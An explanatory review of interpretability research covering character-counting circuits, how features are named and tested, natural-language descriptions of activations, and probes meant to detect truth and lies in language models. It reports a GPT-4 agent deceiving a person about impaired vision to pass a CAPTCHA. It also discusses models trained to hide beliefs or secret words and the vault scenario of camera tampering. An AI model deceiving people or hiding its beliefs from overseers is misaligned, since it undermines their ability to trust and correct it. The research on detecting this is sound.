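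It is still slightly ambiguous whether the state represents the number of characters or the printed length of the line, because the two are proportional when every character has the same width. Gurnee and colleagues mention that a model could in principle infer that a document used a font with varying character widths and count pixels instead. Researchers could distinguish the two by testing the model on lines wrapped by printed length that contain many narrow or wide letters.

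It also helps that the count has one main use, which shows up in the prediction of a single token. Related work suggests the comparison with a target length has more uses. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) studied Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as it wrote sentences with a requested number of words. Three attention heads compared the current position with the target length, using the same kind of curves as in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

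The heads also work when the prompt doesn't state a length. In one experiment, the model processed two random strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters and then continued through a third. The researchers replaced the activations at the ends of the first two strings with activations from strings of 10 to 24 characters, and the model then predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length. In ordinary text, they found the heads' characteristic output near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells. This doesn't prove that the model relies on the heads there. But if Claude 3.5 Haiku also reuses its heads this way, "characters left on the line" is too narrow a description of their output, and "distance to an expected end" would be better. The character count that feeds into the comparison could still keep its narrower meaning.

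### Other models and open questions

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the character count in models with public weights, using lines of up to 150 characters.

| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best probe R² | Layer of best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.744 | 3 |
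| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (four sizes) | 0.363 | 6 |

Most of these models have a similar curve, but the count is easiest to read at a later layer than it is in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Size doesn't explain the differences, because the largest GPT-2 model did far worse than the smaller Pythia-410m. T-Tech suggests that the training data matter more. The count is slightly easier to read in the smaller of the two Pythia models, yet that model predicts far fewer of the breaks, so probes can't establish that a model uses the count. The automatic labels for individual features often missed their role in tracking position.

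Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tested whether Llama-3.1-8B uses the curve to predict line breaks. Removing the three dimensions that contain the curve made the predicted breaks much less accurate, while removing three random dimensions had little or no effect. The researchers then trained the model only to bring its curve closer to a perfect helix, without showing it the correct breaks. Its average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after training on the breaks themselves.

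But when they copied only the improved helix into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9, so most of the improvement must depend on other changes from the training. Copying a different small part of the activations, or activations from later layers, recovered much of the improvement. The helix explains only part of this model's accuracy at breaking lines.

The account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku builds the count leaves out the layers between the attention layers, which affect the count about a quarter as much as attention does. It is also unclear how the model settles on a width when earlier lines differ in length. Gurnee and colleagues wrap the start of the Gettysburg Address at 40 characters, which gives lines of 34, 40 and 39. The limit must be at least 40, because the second line is that long, and at most 41, because "fathers" would have brought the first line to 42. The fourth line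 reaches 37 characters with "all", and "men" would bring it to 41, so "men" fits if the limit is 41 but not if it is 40, and even a model that counted perfectly couldn't tell which from the text.

The model might use the longest line so far, or an average that gives more weight to recent lines. With either, it would break the line before "men", but with an average it would break some other lines too early. The study also doesn't explain how the model handles a next word that spans several tokens, or several likely next words of different lengths.

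## Named features in language models: what switches them on and what they do

A short program can compute the correct character count for any line of text, but no program can do the same for a concept like Texas. Researchers who study such concepts often begin by having a computer divide a model's activity into thousands of features, and only then try to work out what each one stands for. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the work as three steps: split the network into parts, propose a description of each part, and test the descriptions. It treats what activates a part and what effects the part has as separate things to describe.

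### How a feature gets its name

Single neurons are hard to name because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder looks for better units. As Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, set out, it consists of an encoder and a decoder. For an activation vector x, they compute

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

The function σ sets negative or small values to zero. Each number in a is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. Training adjusts the matrices W and the vectors b to bring x̂ as close to x as possible while keeping most of the numbers in a at zero. The autoencoders that Arad and colleagues used have about 16,000 features each.

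Training produces features without names. To name one, researchers usually run the language model on a large collection of texts, gather the passages that activate the feature most, and ask a person or another language model what the passages have in common. Steven Bills and colleagues introduced the automatic version in 2023, using GPT-4 to name the neurons of GPT-2 XL. To score a name, they had a model predict the neuron's activations from the name alone. Feldhus and Kopf note in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) that only 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

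Newer tests are simpler. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a language model describes the passages that most activate a neuron, then uses only this description to sort 20 new passages, ten that activate the neuron and ten that don't. Guessing would score 0.5. Descriptions of neurons scored 0.866 in a network designed to keep few neurons active at once, compared with 0.667 in an ordinary network of the same width.

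*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that feature names score significantly lower on randomly chosen passages than on a mixture including those that activate the feature most strongly. A name can fit a feature's strongest activations but not its weaker ones, which are usually more common.

A name produced this way is a hypothesis about input grounding, namely that a certain kind of passage turns the feature on. It doesn't cover what later layers do with the feature. Other names may fit the same passages. If every passage about Texas contains the word "Texas" or the name of a Texan city, reading more of them won't show whether the feature responds to the topic of Texas or to those words.

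### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin". A person would first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised the answer from similar sentences.

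To find out, the researchers replaced part of the model with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It has 30 million features and is trained to reproduce the output of the layers between the attention layers. They kept the model's attention patterns and added correction terms for whatever the features failed to reproduce. They could then calculate how strongly each feature raised or lowered the others on this prompt and draw the result as an attribution graph. They removed weak connections and manually grouped features with related meanings.

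In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group that makes the model more likely to name a capital. This group and the Texas features together activate features that promote the answer "Austin". The graph also shows a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use both the two-step route and a shortcut.

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. The researchers tested it by setting groups of features in the original model to negative values. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model no longer answered with a capital.

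They then ran the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features replaced the Texas ones. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated these California features, the model answered "Sacramento". Other swaps also changed the answer, although features for places that aren't US states sometimes had to be activated more strongly.

This is good evidence about how the model uses these features. The answer depends on an intermediate state, and later layers combine whatever is in that state with the request for a capital. The researchers chose the labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit the results. The way the intervention holds earlier layers fixed guaranteed some of the predicted effects on other features, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the answer.

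The label "Texas" comes from reading the texts that activate the features, and the experiment mostly doesn't test it. The swap does support the label indirectly, because a person who knew the state capitals could match one group of features to Texas and the other to California without seeing the labels. But the results would be the same if the features stood for the word "Texas", or if they only prepared the answer "Austin". One could test the last possibility by activating the same features in a prompt about a state's largest city. If they stand for Texas, the model should answer "Houston".

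One feature in the Texas group is narrower than the group's name and activates on text about law and government in Texas. Lindsey and colleagues think the legal part hardly matters for this prompt but could matter a lot for others. "Texas" is therefore a good description of what the feature contributes here, though a poor one of the text that activates it.

Such graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are successes. The researchers say that even in these cases they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

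### Two names for one feature

In the Texas example, what activates the features fits well with what they do. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where the two differ. One feature activates mainly on sentences about business and competition, but strengthening it makes the model write about war. Together, these observations suggest a more precise description that covers expressions such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

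Earlier studies had shown signs of a mismatch. In 2023, Jing Huang and colleagues found that neurons named by Bills and colleagues' method lacked causal influence on the concepts in their names. In 2024, Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues found a weak negative correlation between how well a name predicted which texts activated a feature and how well it described the feature's effects.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared three ways of describing about 12,000 features and neurons in four language models. The usual way starts from the passages that activate the feature most. The second, called the logit lens, applies the model's final step, which turns activations into a score for every possible next token, to the feature's direction and lists the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. The third strengthens the feature while the model processes random text, then lists the tokens whose scores change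 most. In each case, a language model turned the passages or tokens into a description.

The researchers tested the descriptions against both inputs and outputs. For inputs, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and a description passed if the first set activated the feature more on average. For outputs, the researchers strengthened the feature in the model under study and had that model write text, then did the same with each of two random features. A judge model then picked the set of texts that best matched the description, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

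Descriptions based on passages were usually better on the input test, and those based on tokens were usually better on the output test, with gaps of up to 15 to 30%. Combining all three methods beat any single one in nearly every comparison. For Gemma-2, a Google model, the combination improved on the best single method by 6 to 10% on both tests.

The researchers also read the two kinds of description for 100 features that had passed both tests. For 41% of the features, the two descriptions were similar. For 23%, they covered different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23%, the tokens suggested a more general concept than the passages did. For the remaining 13%, the descriptions had no clear relation.

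Describing a feature's effects can also help find the inputs that activate it. Up to 29% of the features in some of the Gemma-2 autoencoders seemed "dead" because they never activated on the texts used to name them, but often those texts just lacked the right input. The researchers took a sample of these features and wrote new prompts based on the tokens each one promoted and suppressed. The prompts activated 62% of the sampled features from the model's main activation vectors, but only 9% of those from the layers between the attention layers.

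But Gur-Arieh and colleagues expect token lists to work poorly for features that track position, because no word expresses "between 35 and 55 characters into the line". Their output test is also fairly noisy.

### Choosing features for steering

Arad and colleagues studied which features are good for steering. They gave each feature an input score, which is the share of its most activating tokens that are among the 20 tokens the logit lens gives for it. To get an output score, they strengthened the feature while the model read "In my experience," and measured how much more likely the best-ranked of those 20 tokens became as the next word.

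They scored 100 random features from every layer of two Gemma-2 models. Features in early layers mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero, while late layers showed the reverse. Few features scored high on both. One feature in layer 8 responds to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Strengthening it moderately had no useful effect, and strengthening it a lot made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and strengthening it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

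They then tested steering on AxBench, a benchmark with a set of 500 concepts. The score combines ratings of whether the text includes the concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features, original benchmark result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder features, repeated by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Only features with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
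| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the original benchmark result, but compared with their own unfiltered run, filtering raised the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The filter also removes some concepts along with their features, so the averages don't cover the same concepts. Asking for the concept in the prompt still worked much better.

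The result nevertheless supports choosing features by their effects. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly finds that choosing features only by how their activations correlate with a behaviour makes steering suboptimal on several tasks. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) uses both activations and effects. It picks the 300 features whose activation best separates task prompts from neutral ones, then discards those that barely change the model's output.

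A feature with a low output score can still be useful to the model. Features in the middle layers, where Lindsey and colleagues usually find more abstract features, often had low scores for both input and output. The Texas features might well do little after "In my experience,", because their effect on the answer depends on the word "capital". To find out what such a feature does, researchers need prompts in which the feature is relevant to the output.

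### Names for features of untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a name that predicts new activating passages shows that the model has learned the concept. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion weights and of copies with random weights, then automatically named 100 features from each autoencoder. They gave a language model each name and passages with some tokens marked, and asked it whether the marked tokens activate the feature.

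In many settings, the scores for trained and random networks were similar, especially for the larger models. As a control, the researchers replaced each token's input vector with fresh random noise every time the token appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance level.

The control suggests an explanation. A random network scrambles a given word in much the same way each time, so an autoencoder can still find a direction that responds to "Texas". The name "the word Texas" would then be correct, but it would describe a pattern in the text that survives the random weights. It would not be evidence that the network had learned anything about Texas.

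Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models, this spread increased in later layers, which fits more abstract features. In random models, features tended to stay tied to one or a few tokens. The researchers don't conclude that autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained models. Earlier work had also found clear differences in naming scores between trained and random one-layer models, but an average naming score can miss these differences. A test of features' effects would be harder for a random network to pass, because such a network produces no meaningful text to steer.

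As a practical remedy, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) propose running every method on a copy of the network with random weights too, and counting only what goes beyond that baseline. In their example, simple probes on a BERT model with random weights predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. Their title, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found activity related to human emotions in a dead salmon. They call beating the baseline a very low bar, since different explanations may still fit the trained network equally well.

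### One activation, two lists of features

Even in a trained model, the list of features depends on the autoencoder. Suppose the activation vector on some text is (3, 2). One autoencoder has a "Texas" direction, (1, 0), and a "law" direction, (0, 1), so it splits the vector into 3 units of Texas and 2 of law. Another has the same "Texas" direction and a "Texas law" direction, (0.71, 0.71), so it splits the vector into 1 unit of Texas and about 2.8 of Texas law. Both splits add up to the vector and use two features.

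This affects both kinds of test. If the vector is (2, 2), the second autoencoder represents it with "Texas law" alone, so its "Texas" feature stays off although the text is about Texas. Removing "Texas" leaves (0, 2) with the first autoencoder, but with the second it leaves the vector unchanged at (2, 2). Two researchers could therefore report different effects for a feature with the same name and direction.

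According to Hu and colleagues, a 2025 study by Leask and colleagues concluded that features are not a unique way to divide a model's activity. They also cite a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues, which found that single features can change from one autoencoder to another while the subspaces they occupy remain similar, as in the example, where both pairs of directions span the same plane. Claims about groups of related features, such as the Texas group, may therefore be more reliable than claims about one feature. However, Lindsey and colleagues grouped the features by hand, which adds another judgement.

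### Descriptions in whole sentences

Since late 2025, several methods have had a model describe activations in ordinary language instead of using a list of features. The model in *Activation Oracles* (2025) answers questions about activations that researchers insert into its prompt. It learns from cases with known answers. In one test, it has to recover a secret word that another model has learned to hide.

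Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train a pair of models without such answers. One turns an activation vector into a few paragraphs of text, and the other tries to recover the vector from that text. Both first learn from summaries of the passages that produced the activations, and training then rewards accurate recovery. After training, the recovered vectors account for 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

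The researchers had another model extract the descriptions' factual claims about the input passage and check them against it. A substantial share of the claims were false, and this share stayed about the same throughout training. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, a description named a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more reliable.

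The researchers edited descriptions to test whether the model uses the concepts in them. Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends a rhyme about grabbing a carrot with "rabbit". They took the description from the end of the first line, changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and turned the original and edited descriptions back into vectors. Adding the difference between the two vectors to the model's activations changed the rhyme about half the time.

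This edit might just promote the word "mouse". Another experiment avoids that problem. The user asks for an odd number, but according to the instructions even numbers earn a reward, and the model usually gives an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description. With the resulting vector, the model gave odd numbers more often than with a random vector. Such tests support only the edited part of the description.

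Denamganaï (2026) proved in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that accurate recovery can't establish what the words mean. Suppose the first model always wrote "Texas" for Ohio and "Ohio" for Texas. If the second model learned the same code, it would recover the vectors just as well, but a human reader would be wrong every time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing descriptions or translating them into French hardly affected recovery, but this wouldn't reveal such a swap, because a translator keeps the names. Starting from ordinary summaries makes a complete swap unlikely but doesn't prevent smaller shifts in meaning.

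Denamganaï therefore tested what a reader can learn from the descriptions. The test used 96 conversations from WildChat, a dataset of people's conversations with ChatGPT, and Qwen2.5-7B processed each one to supply an activation. For each conversation, a language model wrote short true accounts and up to eight false versions of each, with one or two details changed. A judge model then tried to pick the true account using only the description of one activation near the end of the conversation. Some false versions are easy to spot without any evidence, so the score takes this into account:

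gain = (A − F) / (1 − F)

A is the share of false versions that the judge ranks below the true one, counting ties as half. F is the same share when the judge gets a description from a different conversation. If A is 0.615 and F is 0.56, the gain is about 12%.

That gain was for Qwen, and the gain for Google's Gemma-3-12B was about 25%. With the transcript instead of the description, the gain was 92 to 100%. An activation oracle reached 19% on Gemma, although it received only a generic request to describe the text, which isn't how its developers trained it. The descriptions helped much more in identifying which conversation an activation came from, with gains of 58 to 74% for Qwen. Methods that read the activation directly also gained no more than about 30% on the changed details, so part of the problem may be that these details are hard to extract from a single activation.

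In another test, the prompt contained a multiple-choice question and a hint. Denamganaï ran the model without the hint to determine whether it had caused the model's answer. A linear probe could detect from the activations whether it had, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. This is a more serious failure than the missing details, because a reader can't get this information from the transcript.

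Two simpler checks help with any method of this kind. The first is to count how often a word appears where it shouldn't. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes how fine-tuning changed the activations of a series of models, each with its own target word. For one base model, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions for which it was the wrong word, so its presence in a description is weak evidence that it is the target. The second check is to sample several answers and see whether they agree. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found that asking an oracle for a numerical confidence gave no useful signal. When it answered in free text, agreement among twenty answers was the best guide to whether it was right.

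### How to read a feature label

Suppose a report says that a model has a feature for Texas. A reader can check it in four steps:

1. Find out what the label is based on. It may come from passages that activate the feature, from tokens that the feature promotes, or from changes in the model's answers.
2. Look at which texts the researchers used. They should include random passages and near misses, such as text about Oklahoma or about Dallas in Oregon, and the same method should do worse on a network with random weights.
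3. Check whether anyone intervened on the feature in the original model, on which prompts, and whether a random change of the same size had a smaller effect.
4. Reword the label to match the evidence. Passages alone support "active on text about Texas". A successful swap like the one above supports adding "and leads to the answer Austin when the prompt asks for a capital".

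## Truth and lie detectors: when a close correlate is not enough

A small difference in what a feature stands for can matter a great deal when the subject is truth, even though it often makes little difference whether a feature stands for Texas or for Texan law. AI safety researchers would like to tell from a model's activity whether it takes a statement to be true, meaning that some internal state marks the statement as true and affects what the model does next. They can't rely on the model's answers alone, because it may repeat a misconception that was common in its training text, give answers that human raters liked but couldn't check, or state something that it otherwise treats as false. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, cite an agent based on GPT-4 that needed a person's help with a CAPTCHA, an online test meant to keep out machines. The agent wrote in its private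 notes that it should "make up an excuse", then claimed to have impaired vision.

### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the general problem with an imaginary vault, where an AI system protects a diamond using plans too complicated for people to follow. Part of the system, the predictor, takes camera footage and a plan and predicts what the camera will show next. People pick the plans whose predicted footage looks good. But the footage would also look good if someone tampered with the camera or replaced the diamond with a fake. The predictor must represent the tampering in some way, because otherwise it couldn't predict the footage correctly.

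The obvious remedy is to add a reporter, a second output that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters this training could produce. The direct translator converts the predictor's internal state into the terms of the question. If the predictor stores what is at each point in space, the direct translator checks the points inside the vault for a diamond. The human simulator instead predicts what a person who saw the footage would answer.

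People answer the training cases correctly, so both reporters fit the data perfectly. But when a plan fools the camera, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". The same problem arose with handwritten digits, where wrong readings still gave every training sum correctly. With the reporters, the problem gets worse if people make mistakes in training, because the human simulator reproduces those mistakes and so fits the data better than the direct translator.

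People would use the two reporters' answers in the same way, so the reporters differ in world grounding. When one says "The diamond is in the room", the sentence stands for the position of a diamond, and when the other says it, the sentence stands for how things look to a person. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Wentworth had the same task in mind when he asked what the nodes of an unlabelled diagram correspond to.

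### A score of 95%

An ordinary test can easily miss the difference. Suppose a researcher tests probes on 1,000 statements, and common belief is right about 950 of them and wrong about the other 50. One probe detects common belief perfectly. Another detects truth but makes mistakes on a random tenth of the statements.

| Probe | All 1,000 statements | 950 where belief is right | 50 where belief is wrong |
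|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect detector of common belief | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| Truth detector with random mistakes | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Anyone who looked only at the overall score would choose the detector of common belief. But the last 50 statements are the only ones on which a truth detector could correct what most people think. If the people who label the statements share all 50 misconceptions, the labels will hide the problem completely, because the detector of common belief will score 100% and a perfect truth detector will score 95%.

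On simple statements such as "Paris is in France", truth, common belief, how likely the sentence is as a piece of text, and what the speaker in the text would say nearly always agree, so a direction in the activations could follow any of them. As with the garden controller's "rain" variable, what the direction represents determines what counts as an error. A direction that marks a popular falsehood as true is wrong if it represents truth, but not if it represents common belief.

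### Searching for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid depending on human labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", they gave the model one text that answered "yes" and one that answered "no". A probe turned the activations for the two texts into probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻, and training made the following quantity as small as possible:

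[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The part in square brackets is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. The rest of the formula penalizes the probe for outputting 0.5 for everything. For example, if p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the total is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

Across five models and ten datasets, the probes answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy didn't fall, which was especially encouraging for lie detection.

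However, exchanging p⁺ and p⁻ leaves the formula unchanged, so a detector of falsehood satisfies it as well as a detector of truth does. Burns and colleagues chose between the two by accuracy, which requires some labels. They note that one could in principle choose without labels by using statements joined by "and", presumably because a joined statement is true less often than its parts.

The formula also allows much worse confusions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that any yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies it perfectly. If h is 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the others, then the probabilities p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the total is zero.

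The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, so the researchers trained probes on Chinchilla, a language model from DeepMind. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts that asked whether a film review was positive. Many of the probes separated the two words perfectly, and their accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. In a more realistic version, the prompt reported what a character named Alice thought of the review, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues add that these probes may just detect whether two words in the prompt match, rather than follow Alice's opinion.

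These experiments show which changes in the text change the probe's reading, so they concern input grounding. They also give reason to expect that better methods will have trouble. A model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs may be about as consistent as the model's own.

### Negations, likely text and causal tests

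Human labels don't remove the problem. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on labelled statements about subjects such as animals, cities and companies. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) repeated this with a larger model and then tested the probes on negated statements. One probe was right on 82.6% of scientific facts but on only 40.8% of their negations, which is worse than guessing. Training on the original facts and on negated statements about companies raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 52.6%.

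Researchers can add negations to the training data, but some alternatives to truth are much harder to exclude. Levinstein and Herrmann list several, including "true and commonly believed", "true and easily verified online" and "accepted by the scientific community". To separate these properties from truth, researchers would need statements that are true but not commonly believed, or true but not verifiable, and those are the statements people are least able to label correctly.

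Marks and Tegmark tested the alternative explanation that the probes only detect likely text. They used simple statements about cities, numbers and Spanish words, along with negations. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B (a language model from Meta) gives "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the sentence false. For negated city statements, the correlation between truth and the model's probability was −0.63. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on this kind of data. Probes trained on number comparisons were right on more than 95% of statements about Spanish words. This is good evidence that the larger models represent something more than likelihood.

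They also tested use. The prompt gave a few statements labelled TRUE or FALSE and then a new one, such as a false translation of a Spanish word. The researchers added the candidate direction to the activations at the end of the new statement and measured

effect = (D* − D) / (D_true − D)

D is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" for false statements. D* is the same difference after the intervention, and D_true is the difference for true statements. If D is −0.6, D_true is 0.6 and D* is 0.42, the effect is 1.02 / 1.2 = 0.85. An effect of 1 would mean the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones.

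The table shows results for LLaMA-2-13B. The difference of means is the vector from the average false statement to the average true one, or from the average unlikely text to the average likely text. Logistic regression is the usual way to train a linear probe.

| Data used to find the direction | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| City statements and their negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 |
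| City statements and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 |

The two methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well when trained on true and false statements, so a probe's accuracy is weak evidence about whether the model uses its direction. The strong effect of the direction for likely text is harder to interpret, because the new statements were ordinary translations, for which truth and the probability assigned by the larger LLaMA model have a correlation of 0.95. The intervention therefore can't separate truth from probability well. Negated translations, with a correlation of −0.89, would make a better test.

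Marks and Tegmark say they can't use their simple statements to separate truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) later found that probes trained on simple statements also work on logical combinations of statements and on short question answering. But it concludes that these probes probably still capture an overlap between accepted belief and fact, and it leaves open whether models use the directions the probes find.

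### Standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for counting an internal state as a belief. Each is a matter of degree:

- Accuracy: the state is mostly right about settled questions that the model should be able to answer.
- Coherence: it follows logic and doesn't depend on wording. If it marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should do the same for "the dog is to the left of the cup".
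- Uniformity: the same way of reading it works for cities, numbers and other subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it in producing its output.

They illustrate use with a prompt that offers a choice of an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple for going out in the rain. If researchers push the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it relied on those activations as a belief. This test is more demanding than asking for the label "TRUE", because the question doesn't mention truth.

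A state that stands for common belief could still do well on all four criteria. It would be accurate about settled questions and work across many subjects, and a model could use it to predict what people write. Coherence might expose it in some cases. If six people in ten believe A, six believe B and only two believe both, then A and B are each common beliefs, but "A and B" is not. People rarely disagree this way about settled facts, so the test would have to use disputed statements. Coherence tests can include these because they don't need correct labels.

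The standards mainly address use and input grounding. In a footnote, Herrmann and Levinstein set aside symbol grounding and reference, which belong to world grounding. They also treat Harding's misrepresentation condition as redundant, because any state that represents truth could assign the wrong truth value to a statement.

### Whose beliefs?

A lie detector should track what the model believes, even when the belief is wrong, but the usual training labels record the facts. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a model may have learned nothing about a subject, such as the city of Bissau. A probe with only two possible outputs will still give one of them, which may reflect how people labelled the training data. There is some evidence that probes trained on facts nevertheless detect beliefs. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) applied such probes to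 models' answers, and the readings helped predict when a model would retract an answer.

Role-play makes the question harder, because a language model can write as a climate scientist or as someone who thinks climate change is a hoax. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) defines a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant. The researchers collected 8,916 responses from three models, which answered both as an assistant and as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician.

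In this collection, a reader can identify the false answers from the instructions alone, because only the characters give false answers. The researchers therefore also put true and false answers after the same character's instructions. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested then failed to distinguish the true answers from the false ones. To find out why, the researchers built three tests, each of which made truth conflict with one other property: likelihood, a character's private belief, or obedience to a formatting instruction. Every earlier probe failed at least one test. A new linear probe passed all three after training on elementary facts and on correct answers that conflicted with an instruction.

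The 1,000 statements need this kind of test, which gives much better evidence about input grounding than another high average score would. It still doesn't separate the assistant's belief from the truth, because von Klinski and colleagues discarded questions that the ordinary assistant got wrong, so the two always agree on the remaining questions.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, asked whether playing a character changes what a model itself marks as true. They used false claims that the character would have accepted, such as the belief among Darwin's contemporaries that an ether carries light. On their scale, the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. They also prefilled the claims as the model's own statements, then challenged the claims and counted how often the model defended them.

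| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Shift towards "true" | Claims defended |
|---|---|---|
| Answers written in character | 0.05 | 14% |
| Open Character Training, which adds a written account of the character's outlook | 0.12 | 62% |
| Training that causes broadly harmful behaviour | 0.28 | 56% |

The comparison with the last row is rough because that row uses different claims, mainly false and harmful ones. But in the middle row, the model often defends claims even though the probe's reading moves only a little, so the probe and the challenge can't both be simple measures of how strongly a model believes something.

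Training on in-character answers raised the outdated claims' score by only 0.05, to 0.43, so they must have started at around 0.38, well above other falsehoods. One explanation is that the direction partly follows how often people have asserted a claim. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

### Lies on instruction and lies from training

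Researchers usually test lie detectors by instructing a model to lie. A model that learned in training to hide something might be different, but testing a detector fairly on that case requires a model that says one thing and believes another. Fine-tuning a model to say that the sky is green isn't enough, because the model might come to believe the claim or learn the sentence as a reflex.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models with hidden beliefs or behaviours and looked for signs of the beliefs in their written reasoning. Some of the models treat the user as female but deny knowing the user's gender. Asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, such a model may write "je suis allée", with the feminine ending. It has used the belief in a task that isn't about gender, which is close to the umbrella test. On new tasks of this sort, models trained from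 one base model showed the trained belief in 60% of cases, and those trained from the other did so in 78%. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) instead attributes a belief to a model when it answers related questions consistently.

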